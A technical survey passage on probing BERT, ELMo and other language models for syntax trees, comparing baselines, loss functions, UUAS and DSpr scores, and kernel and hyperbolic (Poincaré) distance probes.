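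Every edge in a Pythagorean embedding has a squared length of 1. In BERT, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Edges for verb particles (the "up" in "give up") and adverbial clauses were among the shortest. Those for fixed expressions of several words, loosely joined clauses and passive auxiliaries (the "was" in "was chased") were among the longest. Prepositions were also unexpectedly close to words they relate to.

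Such differences can produce wrong edges in the recovered tree. If a word is at distance 2.5 from its head but at the correct distance of 2 from another of the head's dependents, the minimum spanning tree will attach the word to that dependent instead of the head.

Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. This is geometrically possible because Layer and Rhodes's construction works for edges of any length. But the averages alone can't establish that BERT uses a weighted tree, because relations also differ in other ways, such as how far apart the two words usually are in the sentence.

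Unlike the ideal geometry, real embeddings also represent edges differently depending on their depth in the tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that probes on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B recovered fewer edges as the head word's depth increased. At a depth of 10, a trained probe did about as well as the model's untransformed vectors.

Wattenberg and Viégas, who also worked on the 2019 paper, regard squared distance as natural for trees, and point to a proposal that the difference between two words' vectors encodes their grammatical relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues used that idea to train their probe to make edges of the same type parallel and edges of different types perpendicular. This is another departure from the Pythagorean embedding, in which no two edges of a sentence are parallel.

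In "A dog chased the cat", the edges dog–A and cat–the are both determiner edges. If both were represented by the same step, "A" and "the" would be at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4. The minimum spanning tree would still be right, because all four true edges would still be shorter than any other link. But in "big red dog", "big" and "red" both modify "dog", so identical steps would put them at the same point, and the decoded tree would join them to each other. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, note the same problem for family trees, where three sisters are all siblings of one another.

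The probe that aligned edges by type recovered as many edges as an ordinary structural probe. An embedding can evidently be far from the ideal shape and still keep most of the tree, so a high UUAS is poor evidence that the edges are perpendicular.

### Why a model would learn this geometry

The existence of exact embeddings plausibly explains why probes train better with squared distance, but it doesn't explain why a model trained to predict words would place them this way. The theorems show that each tree has its own exact embedding, whereas the structural probe needs one matrix that works for every sentence. Researchers also chose squared distance before fitting the matrix, which is partly why the fitted distances are roughly squared distances.

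*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that deep transformers can predict the next word for grammars whose trees have a fixed depth. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it does not show whether training would produce them.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a tree-like geometry from the statistics of text, but their trees are taxonomies of meaning, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, rather than syntax trees. Words closer in the taxonomy appear near each other more often. They prove that if this co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in the taxonomy, the main directions of simple word embeddings separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones. They found the same pattern in the output vectors of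 Gemma 2B, and conclude that the pattern need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Their geometry isn't Pythagorean, though, because squared distance doesn't grow by equal amounts with each step in the tree. With the values they fitted for a taxonomy of organisms, words one, two and three steps apart would be at squared distances of about 2.8, 3.6 and 3.8, which are in the right order but level off. A parse tree also changes from sentence to sentence, so "dog" and "cat" have no fixed tree distance that co-occurrence counts could reflect. Any similar account of syntax would have to explain how the layers compute new positions for each sentence.

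*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies such a computation in small GPT-2-style models trained on an artificial grammar. The models learn, in stages, to run a version of the inside–outside algorithm, a standard parsing method that combines evidence from within and around each phrase. Models trained on a single tree shape develop very different circuits from those trained on many. According to the paper, researchers do not yet understand how language models learn the geometry that Diego-Simón and colleagues found. The paper proposes using artificial grammars of this kind to investigate the question.

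## Choosing the baselines, the training loss and the score

Linking each word to the next gives a UUAS of 75% on "A dog chased the cat", so a probe's score means little until we compare it with baselines that use simpler information. The score also depends on the training loss, and UUAS and DSpr can rank the same two probes in opposite orders.

### What a guess would score

A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees, by Cayley's formula, which gives n^(n−2) trees on *n* labelled points. A random guess is rarely exactly right, but it is much more likely to earn partial credit. Sixteen of the 124 wrong trees for the example contain three of its four edges, so about one guess in seven would score 75% or more. The average guess scores 40%, because a random tree uses *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so it includes any given edge with probability 2/*n*.

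A 20-word sentence has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible trees, and the average guess scores only 10%. The tree count exaggerates the difficulty, because real sentences use a small and predictable part of the space. In English, a tree's edges normally don't cross when drawn above the sentence, and *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* points out that far fewer trees meet this condition. Only 55 of the 125 five-word trees do, and about 1.6 × 10¹³ of the 20-word ones. *A Data-free Universal Prior over Syntactic Structures* (2026) found that a simple model of tree shape, built without language data, gave real trees from 138 languages systematically higher probabilities than the uniform distribution implied by Cayley's formula.

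Beating random trees is therefore too easy to be more than weak evidence that a probe has recovered syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* includes random distances only as a lower bound.

### The four original baselines

Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines that contain information useful for training a parser but cannot parse by themselves. They reported these results on the Penn Treebank's test sentences:

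| Baseline | Information available | UUAS | DSpr | Root accuracy | NSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | word order | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0 | each word's spelling | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Distance-weighted average | a blend of the sentence's words, mostly nearby ones | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | the whole sentence, mixed by random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |

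The chain baseline links each word to the next and needs no training. It scores 48.9 because almost half the edges in this treebank join neighbouring words, so a probe that scores about 49 may encode only the words' positions.

ELMo's layer 0 shows how well the probe can do by learning which words tend to go together. It does worse than the chain because its vectors contain no positions. In "Yesterday the dog chased the cat", both occurrences of "the" have the same vector, so every matrix places them at distance zero. The minimum spanning tree then joins them directly, although they are four steps apart in the true tree.

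Word identity is much more useful for predicting depth. A probe on layer 0 finds the root in 54.3% of sentences, compared with 2.9% for the chain, presumably because main verbs are often roots and articles almost never are. A depth probe that finds the root half the time may therefore have learned little more than which words are verbs.

The distance-weighted average gives each word a blend of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word. In "A dog chased the cat", the vector for "chased" is two fifths "chased", one fifth each "dog" and "the", and one tenth each "A" and "cat". Neighbouring words get similar blends, so their vectors are close and carry information about word order. This baseline scores only 2.8 points above the chain, so blending in the neighbours by a fixed rule is not enough to explain ELMo's score of 77.0.

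### Why the untrained network matters most

The untrained baseline passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer the same size as ELMo's, but with random weights. The layer still carries information from word to word, so each vector partly reflects the surrounding words and their order. Hewitt and Manning inspected the resulting trees and found that most were chains with simple deviations.

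The untrained layer receives the same input as ELMo's layer 1 and has the same capacity, so the 17.2-point difference between them comes from training the recurrent layer on text. ELMo might beat any of the other three baselines simply because its vectors contain more information about the sentence.

This doesn't capture everything that training contributed, because the baseline's layer-0 vectors are also trained. The comparison is harder to interpret for BERT, because BERT is a transformer and the baseline is an untrained recurrent layer. BERT-large's lead of 22.7 points therefore combines the effects of training, architecture and size. BERT with random weights would be a closer baseline. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) tested this with a different kind of probe, and all its probes were considerably less accurate on the untrained BERT than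 on the trained one.

A trained network's lead over an untrained one also depends on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's head-picking experiments, a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, found 79.9% of heads from the untrained layer and 89.7% from ELMo's layer 1. With a small neural network as the probe, the figures were 86.5% and 92.5%. The gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.0 because the more powerful probe learned more of the task itself.

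Later work has added more baselines. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) trains a convolutional layer that combines each word's vector with those in a fixed window around it. Unlike the distance-weighted average, this layer can learn which nearby words matter, so a model that outperforms it is probably using information from further away. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* measures distances between the model's raw vectors, without a matrix, which shows how much the probe's training adds. Other baselines use the most common tree for a sentence's length, or each word's identity plus its position. These matter most for testing whether a probe relies on meaning or word order.

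A quick check is to score the decoded trees a second time, against the chain. The decoded tree in the earlier worked example has a UUAS of 75% against the true parse but 100% against the chain, so it is the chain. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six models trained on recordings of spoken Dutch. By the end of training, the trees from all six matched the true parses better than they matched chains, while the trees from a baseline model trained on sounds other than speech matched chains better. In the training run that the paper plots in detail, the speech model's syntax score passed the baseline's only after about 50,000 training steps.

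### The same matrix with a parser's loss

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked why a probe should need a loss function of its own when parsing research already had good ones. They kept the structural probe's matrix B and its distance function, so the number of parameters stayed the same. They changed only the loss, to that of a structured perceptron, an established way of training parsers. For each sentence the loss is:

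```
sum of d(i, j) over the edges of the true tree
    − sum of d(i, j) over the edges of the minimum spanning tree
```

Here d(i, j) is the probe's distance between words *i* and *j*. Prim's algorithm finds the minimum spanning tree from the probe's current distances. No spanning tree has a smaller total distance, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the minimum spanning tree is the true tree.

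In the earlier invented example, the true edges have lengths 0.9, 1.3, 1.4 and 0.8, which total 4.4. The decoded tree has chased–the (1.1) in place of chased–cat (1.4), so its total is 4.1 and the loss is 0.3. The three shared edges cancel out. Training therefore pulls "chased" and "cat" together and pushes "chased" and "the" apart, stopping once chased–cat is the shorter link. Hewitt and Manning's loss would also keep adjusting A–dog from 0.9 to 1, although that edge is already in the tree.

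Anyone who uses the perceptron loss should track both UUAS and the loss during training. Halving every distance halves the loss without changing any of the predicted trees, and a matrix of zeros reduces the loss to zero. Hewitt and Manning's loss doesn't have this problem because its targets are fixed numbers.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses on the final layer of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used Universal Dependencies treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. They searched for the best rank, learning rate and dropout rate separately for each loss and language (dropout limits overfitting).

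The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. On DSpr, however, the structural probe scored higher in all nine. The perceptron probe did especially badly on DSpr in Arabic and Japanese. The paper suggests this may be because sentences in those treebanks are longer on average.

They then calculated DSpr from trees decoded from the probe's distances, instead of from the distances themselves. They counted the steps between every pair of words in each decoded tree and correlated these counts with the true tree distances. The structural probe's advantage disappeared, with the perceptron probe ahead by a mean of 0.0006 across the nine languages.

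In English, changing the loss alone made a difference about half as large as BERT-large's lead over the untrained recurrent layer, which is enough to matter. The difference may not be the same size in other set-ups, because this experiment used only the last layer and Hewitt and Manning's scores peaked in the middle layers.

### Which matrix each loss prefers

The perceptron loss needs the matrix to separate pairs of words into "near" and "far", and the minimum spanning tree does the rest. The structural loss needs the distance of every pair. Two possible sets of squared distances for "A dog chased the cat" show how this can lead to different choices:

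- **Near and far:** all four true edges have length 1, and the other six pairs are at distance 2.
- **Almost exact:** every distance is correct except chased–cat, which is 1.6 instead of 1, and chased–the, which is 1.5 instead of 2.

| | Near and far | Almost exact |
|---|---|---|
| Total error over the ten pairs (structural loss, before dividing by length) | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Perceptron loss | 0 | 0.1 |
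| UUAS | 100% | 75% |

The structural loss is lower for the almost exact distances, even though they produce a wrong edge. The perceptron loss is lower for the near-and-far distances, even though they place "chased", "cat" and "the" equally far from "A", when the true distances are 2, 3 and 4. Such ties lower DSpr, and longer sentences have many more of them because a smaller share of their word pairs are edges.

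Decoding a tree first repairs the ties, since counting steps in the correct tree gives the correct distances. This explains why the perceptron probe caught up on the recalculated DSpr, but not why it failed to pull ahead, given that its trees had more correct edges in most languages. Hall Maudslay and colleagues say only that the errors in its trees are pronounced. A plausible reason is that some wrong edges change more distances than others. Attaching an article to the wrong noun moves one word, while attaching a whole clause to the wrong verb changes the distances between every word in the clause and every word outside it. UUAS counts each error as one edge, but the structural loss counts all the affected pairs, so it penalizes the second error more.

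*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* changed the distance function instead of the loss and found a similar split. UUAS improved in all six languages tested, but DSpr improved in only some.

### Edges or global distances

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS. They argue that whoever introduces a metric has to justify it, and DSpr was new, whereas parsing researchers have used UUAS for years and understand it well. They also note that UUAS separates the two probes, while their recalculated DSpr barely does. They think a probe should be simple but has no reason to differ from a parser in any other way, and that a better loss doesn't make it less simple.

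Reviewers of Hewitt and Manning's paper had suggested probing for each word's head, as a parser would. Hewitt and Manning replied that their strict hypothesis concerned a global property of the vector space, the distances between all pairs of words. A good parser would not show whether that hypothesis is true.

Hewitt and Manning also had a linguistic reason for preferring distances. Linguists disagree about some heads, and many treat "the" rather than "cat" as the head of "the cat". A model that followed their analysis would connect "chased" to "the", and UUAS would count that as an error. They argue that distances let a model differ from the treebank on such points while encoding roughly the same overall structure.

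A reviewer of the 2020 paper objected that the perceptron loss builds the tree constraint into training, so the probe can no longer show whether trees arise in the vectors on their own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues considered the concern valid but said it applies equally to the structural probe, which learns from the same trees converted into distances. Both probes do receive the full tree as supervision. But the structural probe has to reproduce the distances themselves, and it can fail at that even when the edges are recoverable, so its success is evidence for a more specific claim.

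The score should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the edges of a parse can be recovered from a model's vectors, UUAS is the right score and the perceptron loss gives the more sensitive test. If the claim is that squared distance in some subspace matches tree distance, DSpr on the probe's own distances is more relevant than the recalculated version, which depends only on the decoded tree. Even the ordinary DSpr is lenient, because it depends only on the order of the distances and not on their sizes.

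### Why random labels don't work for trees

Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct test of whether a probe has learned the task by itself. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random answer that stays the same in every sentence. In a part-of-speech task, for example, "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. The vectors help only by identifying the word, so the probe has to memorise the answers. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If it is low, the probe could have achieved a good score by memorising. According to Barez and colleagues, we can't tell whether a probe with low selectivity has exploited spurious features.

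Control tasks are informative for single words. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The real-task scores are nearly equal, but the control scores show that the network can memorise much more.

For their head-picking probes, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. With a bilinear probe, selectivity was −4.3 for the untrained recurrent layer and 6.7 for ELMo's layer 1, so the probe predicted the random rules more accurately than real syntax from the untrained vectors.

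These rules usually don't produce a tree. Suppose "A" and "the" attach to the last word, "chased" and "cat" attach to the first, and "dog" attaches to itself. Then "dog" is disconnected from the other words, so its distance to them is undefined. A structural probe can't train on this because it needs a distance for every pair of words, though a probe that picks each word's head separately still can. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* leaves out selectivity because control tasks are defined over vocabulary words, while a tree belongs to a whole sentence. One could instead give each sentence a random tree and test whether the probe can memorise it, as some later work on separating syntax from other information does.

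### What to report

At a minimum, a study should report scores on its own test sentences for the chain, a probe on context-free vectors, and a probe on the same model with random weights. It should compute the chain's score rather than reuse the published 48.9, because the share of neighbouring words that are connected in the syntax tree varies with the language, type of text and annotation scheme. Every baseline probe should have the same rank, loss, training sentences and hyperparameter search as the main probe.

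Both UUAS and DSpr are worth reporting, along with which one the conclusion depends on and whether DSpr uses the probe's distances or the decoded tree's. UUAS alone, which is what *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* reports, is enough to compare models probed under the same settings, but not to show that the vectors have the geometry of a tree.

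The main reported result should be the gain over the strongest baseline. For layer 15 of BERT-large, that gain is 22.7 points of UUAS (82.5 against 59.8) and 0.13 in DSpr (0.86 against 0.73). The gain over the chain would be 33.6 points of UUAS, but an untrained recurrent layer achieves about a third of that.

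## Replacing the linear distance with kernels or hyperbolic space

Probes trained with a different loss still applied a linear map and measured ordinary flat distances. In 2021, one paper replaced this distance with a kernel, which can represent a non-linear transformation of the vectors. Another measured distances in hyperbolic space, which is curved and has far more room within a given radius than flat space. Both new probes recovered more edges from BERT's vectors than the linear probe did, which suggested that BERT might not store syntax in a flat, linear form. However, much of the improvement seems to come from how the new distances change training.

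### Distances from kernels

A kernel κ(x, y) gives the dot product of two vectors after some transformation φ, without requiring anyone to compute φ. A squared distance expands into dot products, so a kernel also gives the distance between transformed vectors:

```
‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)
```

If κ is the dot product of Bx and By, this is Hewitt and Manning's distance. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White and colleagues treat probing as metric learning, the general problem of fitting a distance function to examples. That let them borrow three other standard kernels: polynomial, sigmoid and radial basis function (RBF). All three use the same matrix B, so the probe has no more parameters to train than before. The RBF distance starts from the linear probe's squared distance, D:

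```
D                     = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
κ(hᵢ, hⱼ)             = exp(−D / 2σ²)
squared RBF distance  = 1 − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + 1
                      = 2 − 2 exp(−D / 2σ²)
```

The constant σ sets how quickly the kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as two words move apart.

White and colleagues tested the kernels on the last layer of multilingual BERT, with up to 12,000 Universal Dependencies sentences per language:

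| Language | Linear UUAS | Polynomial UUAS | Sigmoid UUAS | RBF UUAS | Linear DSpr | RBF DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
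| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 points, and every gain was statistically significant. DSpr rose in three languages and fell in the other three. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

### Why the RBF kernel can't change the tree

The RBF distance depends on the word vectors only through D, and it always increases with D. For a given matrix B, the linear and RBF distances therefore rank all word pairs in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and the Spearman correlation depend only on that order, so both distances give the same tree, UUAS and DSpr.

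The invented distances for "A dog chased the cat" from the earlier worked example show this, with σ = 1:

| Pair | D | Squared RBF distance |
|---|---|---|
| the–cat | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| A–dog | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| chased–the | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| dog–chased | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| chased–cat | 1.4 | 1.01 |

Prim's algorithm makes the same choices as before and wrongly joins "chased" to "the".

The gain must therefore come from training, which found a different B. If we take the matrix from the English RBF probe and measure plain squared distances with it, UUAS will still be 62.77. So there is a linear map that recovers 62.77% of the edges, and the linear probe's training did not find it. No published reply to the paper seems to make this point, but it is easy to check on any trained RBF probe. The only complication is that in 32-bit arithmetic the squared RBF distance rounds to exactly 2 once D/2σ² exceeds about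 17, which creates ties that the plain distances don't have.

The loss explains why training would find a different matrix. The squared RBF distance, *r*, never exceeds 2, but most tree distances are 2 or more:

```
edge (target 1):                    error = | 1 − r |
any other pair (target t ≥ 2):      error = | t − r | = t − r
```

For a pair that is not an edge, the target *t* only adds a constant to the loss. Training pushes "A" and "chased" apart in the same way as "A" and "the", although the first pair is two steps apart in the tree and the second is four. The loss only distinguishes edges from everything else. (If training uses the distance instead of its square, the ceiling is √2 and the argument still holds.)

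White and colleagues mention the ceiling and add that the gradient shrinks towards zero as words move apart, so the probe concentrates on close pairs. They suggest this partly explains both the higher UUAS and the weaker DSpr. The perceptron loss, which also concentrates on edges, raised UUAS in most languages while lowering DSpr, with the same distance function.

Regularization may have contributed too. White and colleagues used penalties that keep the entries of A = BᵀB small or its rank low, and they attribute the improvement to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization". They don't report a separate score for a linear probe with the same penalties.

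The other two kernels, polynomial and sigmoid, can change the order of the distances. With the simplest quadratic kernel, (Bx · By)², a vector and its opposite are at distance zero, however far apart the linear probe places them. These kernels could therefore have provided evidence of non-linear encoding, but the sigmoid kernel scored below the linear probe in all six languages and the polynomial kernel in four. The polynomial kernel's gains in English and Tamil are worth following up, but the RBF probe did better still in both languages, and a linear distance could reproduce the RBF probe's trees.

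### The resemblance to attention

White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel does well because it resembles BERT's attention. Attention multiplies one word's vector by a matrix K and another's by a matrix Q, then gives the pair a weight proportional to the exponential of the two results' dot product. If every mapped vector Bh had length 1, D would equal 2 minus twice the dot product of the two mapped vectors, so the RBF kernel would also be proportional to the exponential of a dot product.

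The match with attention is loose. Attention uses two different matrices, so "dog" can attend strongly to "chased" without "chased" attending to "dog", while a distance is the same in both directions. The mapped vectors also need not have length 1, and they came from BERT's last layer, whose output is not fed into any attention step. White and colleagues respond to this last point that each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it, so the last layer's vectors should resemble earlier ones.

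Even a close match would not explain the gain, because the exponential doesn't affect which tree the probe finds. In attention, it similarly changes the sizes of the weights but not their order.

### A second non-linear probe

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel results because they found the description of the distance unclear. Their own version applies a non-linear function to each word's mapped vector and then measures the distance between the outputs. On the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, using the English Web Treebank, their RBF probe had a UUAS of 69.71, compared with 66.65 for the linear probe. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.77 and 60.10.

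This is a different probe despite the shared name. Its printed formula turns each word into a single number, exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²), which places the words of a sentence on a line. The minimum spanning tree of points on a line is always a chain, so no word could have more than two neighbours. In "Yesterday a dog chased the cat", such a probe would miss at least one of the three edges at "chased". A score of almost 70 would be surprising under that restriction, so the code may apply the function to each coordinate separately.

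Pal and Pawar also say the linear probe predicts more edges than the RBF probe for the same sentence. That can't happen with minimum spanning trees, which always have one edge fewer than the number of words. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether BERT's syntax is linear.

### Why hyperbolic space has room for trees

A tree in which every node has two children has 1,024 nodes at depth 10. Suppose we draw it on a flat sheet with the root in the centre and each generation one unit further out. The circle for depth 10 has a circumference of about 63, so neighbouring nodes are only 0.06 apart, even where their last common ancestor is the root. The number of nodes doubles with each generation, while the circumference grows by a fixed amount.

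Hyperbolic space is curved like a saddle at every point, so it has more area around each point than a flat sheet does, and the difference grows rapidly with distance. At the standard curvature of −1, a circle of radius *r* has circumference 2π sinh(*r*), which grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra unit of radius. At radius 10 the circumference is about 69,000, which leaves about 68 units for each of the 1,024 nodes.

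The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space drawn inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The scale varies, as it does on a map of the Earth, so equal steps look smaller towards the boundary, which is infinitely far from the centre.

### The Poincaré probe

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, used this ball for a structural probe. The probe reduces each word's vector to 64 numbers with a matrix P, moves the result into the ball, and applies a second matrix, Q, with a hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues included Q to keep training numerically stable and note that it is redundant in theory. Combining their formulas shows why, since the position in the ball depends only on the product B = QP:

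```
u          = Bh
q          = tanh(‖u‖) × u / ‖u‖
d(qᵢ, qⱼ)  = arcosh( 1 + 2‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / ((1 − ‖qᵢ‖²)(1 − ‖qⱼ‖²)) )
```

The second line keeps the direction of u and shrinks its length to less than 1. The third line gives a standard formula for distance in the ball. The loss is Hewitt and Manning's, with d² as the predicted tree distance. For BERT-base, the two matrices together have 53,248 parameters, compared with 589,824 for a full-rank linear probe.

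Unlike the RBF distance, this one can change the order of the pairs. Two vectors u at a flat distance of 1 end up at a hyperbolic distance of 2 if they lie on the same line from the centre. If they lie side by side, about two units out, the hyperbolic distance is about 5.4. The order-preservation argument therefore doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' distance probe, which had these scores on the Penn Treebank:

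| Vectors | Flat UUAS | Poincaré UUAS | Flat DSpr | Poincaré DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

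Unlike the RBF kernel, the Poincaré probe improved both UUAS and DSpr without raising the scores of the two baselines. Its lead over the flat probe was larger for long sentences and for relations that tend to join distant words. The best curvature was about −1, and the scores approached the flat probe's as the curvature approached zero. Chen and colleagues argue that a flat probe may underestimate how much syntax BERT encodes, especially in deep trees, but they say they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

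### Whether curvature explains the gain

The depth probe is a useful check on whether curvature helps, because every Poincaré depth probe is equivalent to a flat one. The distance from the centre of the ball to a word is 2‖Bh‖, so the squared distance is 4‖Bh‖², which a flat probe can reproduce with the matrix 2B. Yet root accuracy rose from 88.0% with the flat probe to 91.3% with the Poincaré probe on layer 7 of BERT-base, and from 90.1% to 91.7% on layer 16 of BERT-large. Curvature can't be responsible for these gains, so they must come from another difference, such as the lower rank, the use of two matrices or the training run. The flat scores in the comparison are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published.

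For the distance probe, Chen and colleagues trained flat alternatives that also had two matrices, with or without a simple non-linear function between them. On layer 7 of BERT-base:

| Probe | BERT-base UUAS | BERT-base DSpr | ELMo layer 0 UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flat matrices | 79.9 | 0.84 | 26.7 |
| With ReLU | 84.0 | 0.88 | 29.5 |
| With sigmoid | 84.5 | 0.88 | 29.8 |
| With tanh | 84.0 | 0.88 | 29.6 |
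| Poincaré | 83.7 | 0.88 | 25.8 |

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, while sigmoid and tanh squash each number into a fixed range. None of these functions involves trees or curvature, but probes using them did at least as well as the Poincaré probe. Adding only the second matrix made almost no difference. So some non-linearity seems to help, but it doesn't have to be hyperbolic.

The last column is the best evidence for the Poincaré probe. The flat non-linear probes also gained about three points on ELMo layer 0, where the vectors have no context, which suggests that these probes learned a little more of the task themselves. Subtracting each probe's score on that layer leaves a gain of 57.9 points for the Poincaré probe and at most 54.7 for the others.

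That baseline is a weak test because each of its vectors contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so no geometry could recover much of a tree from them. Chen and colleagues left out the strongest of the original baselines, the untrained recurrent layer, which mixes in context without having learned any syntax. They also added a trainable recurrent layer to the probe, which turned it into a parser. On ELMo layer 0, this parser reached a UUAS of 68.4 with flat distances and 74.1 with hyperbolic ones. Hyperbolic distance can therefore make trees easier to learn even when the input vectors don't contain them. With ELMo layer 1 as input, the two parsers were nearly equal, at 87.8 and 87.4.

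The usual argument for hyperbolic space also fits this probe poorly. Crowding is a problem mainly in few dimensions, and in 64 dimensions a Pythagorean embedding already fits the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words exactly. Hyperbolic space also resembles a tree when points are far apart and distances are left unsquared. The shortest route between two branches then passes close to where they meet, so distances add up along the path. But Chen and colleagues matched squared distances to tree distances. If unsquared distances add up, a path of two equal edges has four times the squared distance of one edge, when the tree requires twice. Their loss therefore favours positions fairly close together, where the space is less tree-like.

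Crowding should matter more in two dimensions. When Chen and colleagues trained a single two-dimensional probe for both distance and depth on BERT-base, UUAS rose from 24.3 with no curvature to 40.5 at a curvature of −1, still below the chain baseline's 48.9. A curvature of −0.1 already gave 38.7, although such a space is nearly flat over one or two edges. Two perpendicular steps of length 1 give a squared distance of 2.03 there, compared with 2 in flat space and 2.29 at a curvature of −1. Such a slight curvature probably does not account for most of the gain.

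### Hyperbolic probes of recent models

Recent studies of syntax have mostly kept the flat, linear probe, while researchers have begun using hyperbolic probes to study reasoning. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares flat and hyperbolic probes on logic problems given to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and Qwen2.5, an ordinary instruction-following model. The hyperbolic probes performed about equally well at every layer. The flat probes performed worse in the late layers of DeepSeek-R1, but not in those of Qwen2.5.

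Flat probes can also find trees in reasoning models. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small binary trees and asked for the path from one node to another. Their linear probes recovered distance and depth from the vectors of the nodes in the answer, using at most five dimensions for distance. A distance probe trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 still worked on trees of depth 3 and 4. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes may miss non-linear structure.

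Other researchers train hyperbolic maps to steer a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperGuide*, mapped partial solutions to mathematics and coding problems into a Poincaré ball and used directions in it to guide the next step. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, trained a hyperbolic probe to order a model's internal states by the model's uncertainty about the next token. Using the probe to adjust the most uncertain states raised accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 1.1 points, while a flat probe trained in the same way gave no average improvement. The flat probe is a proper control, but the experiment tested uncertainty rather than syntax.

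Researchers can also measure how tree-like a model's vectors are without training a probe. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports tree-like structure in token embeddings, with frequent words near the centre and rare ones further out, but this structure concerns the vocabulary rather than the parse of a sentence. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues compared distances among the tokens of a prompt in ten models. They found the middle layers least tree-like, although syntactic probes tend to do best there. Their numbers need checking before anyone relies on this result. On their scale 0 means a perfect tree, and the middle layers score about 0.996, but their stated formula can't exceed 0.5 for any distances that obey the triangle inequality.

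Research on models that combine images and text tests more directly whether curvature matters. Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, took four such models that place their outputs in hyperbolic space and removed the step that introduces the curvature. Average scores changed by less than a quarter of a point. During training, all four models had reduced their curvature to the lowest value allowed, and flat versions trained from scratch did about as well. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), an audit of the same type of model, likewise warns that a visible hierarchy doesn't imply a hyperbolic encoding.

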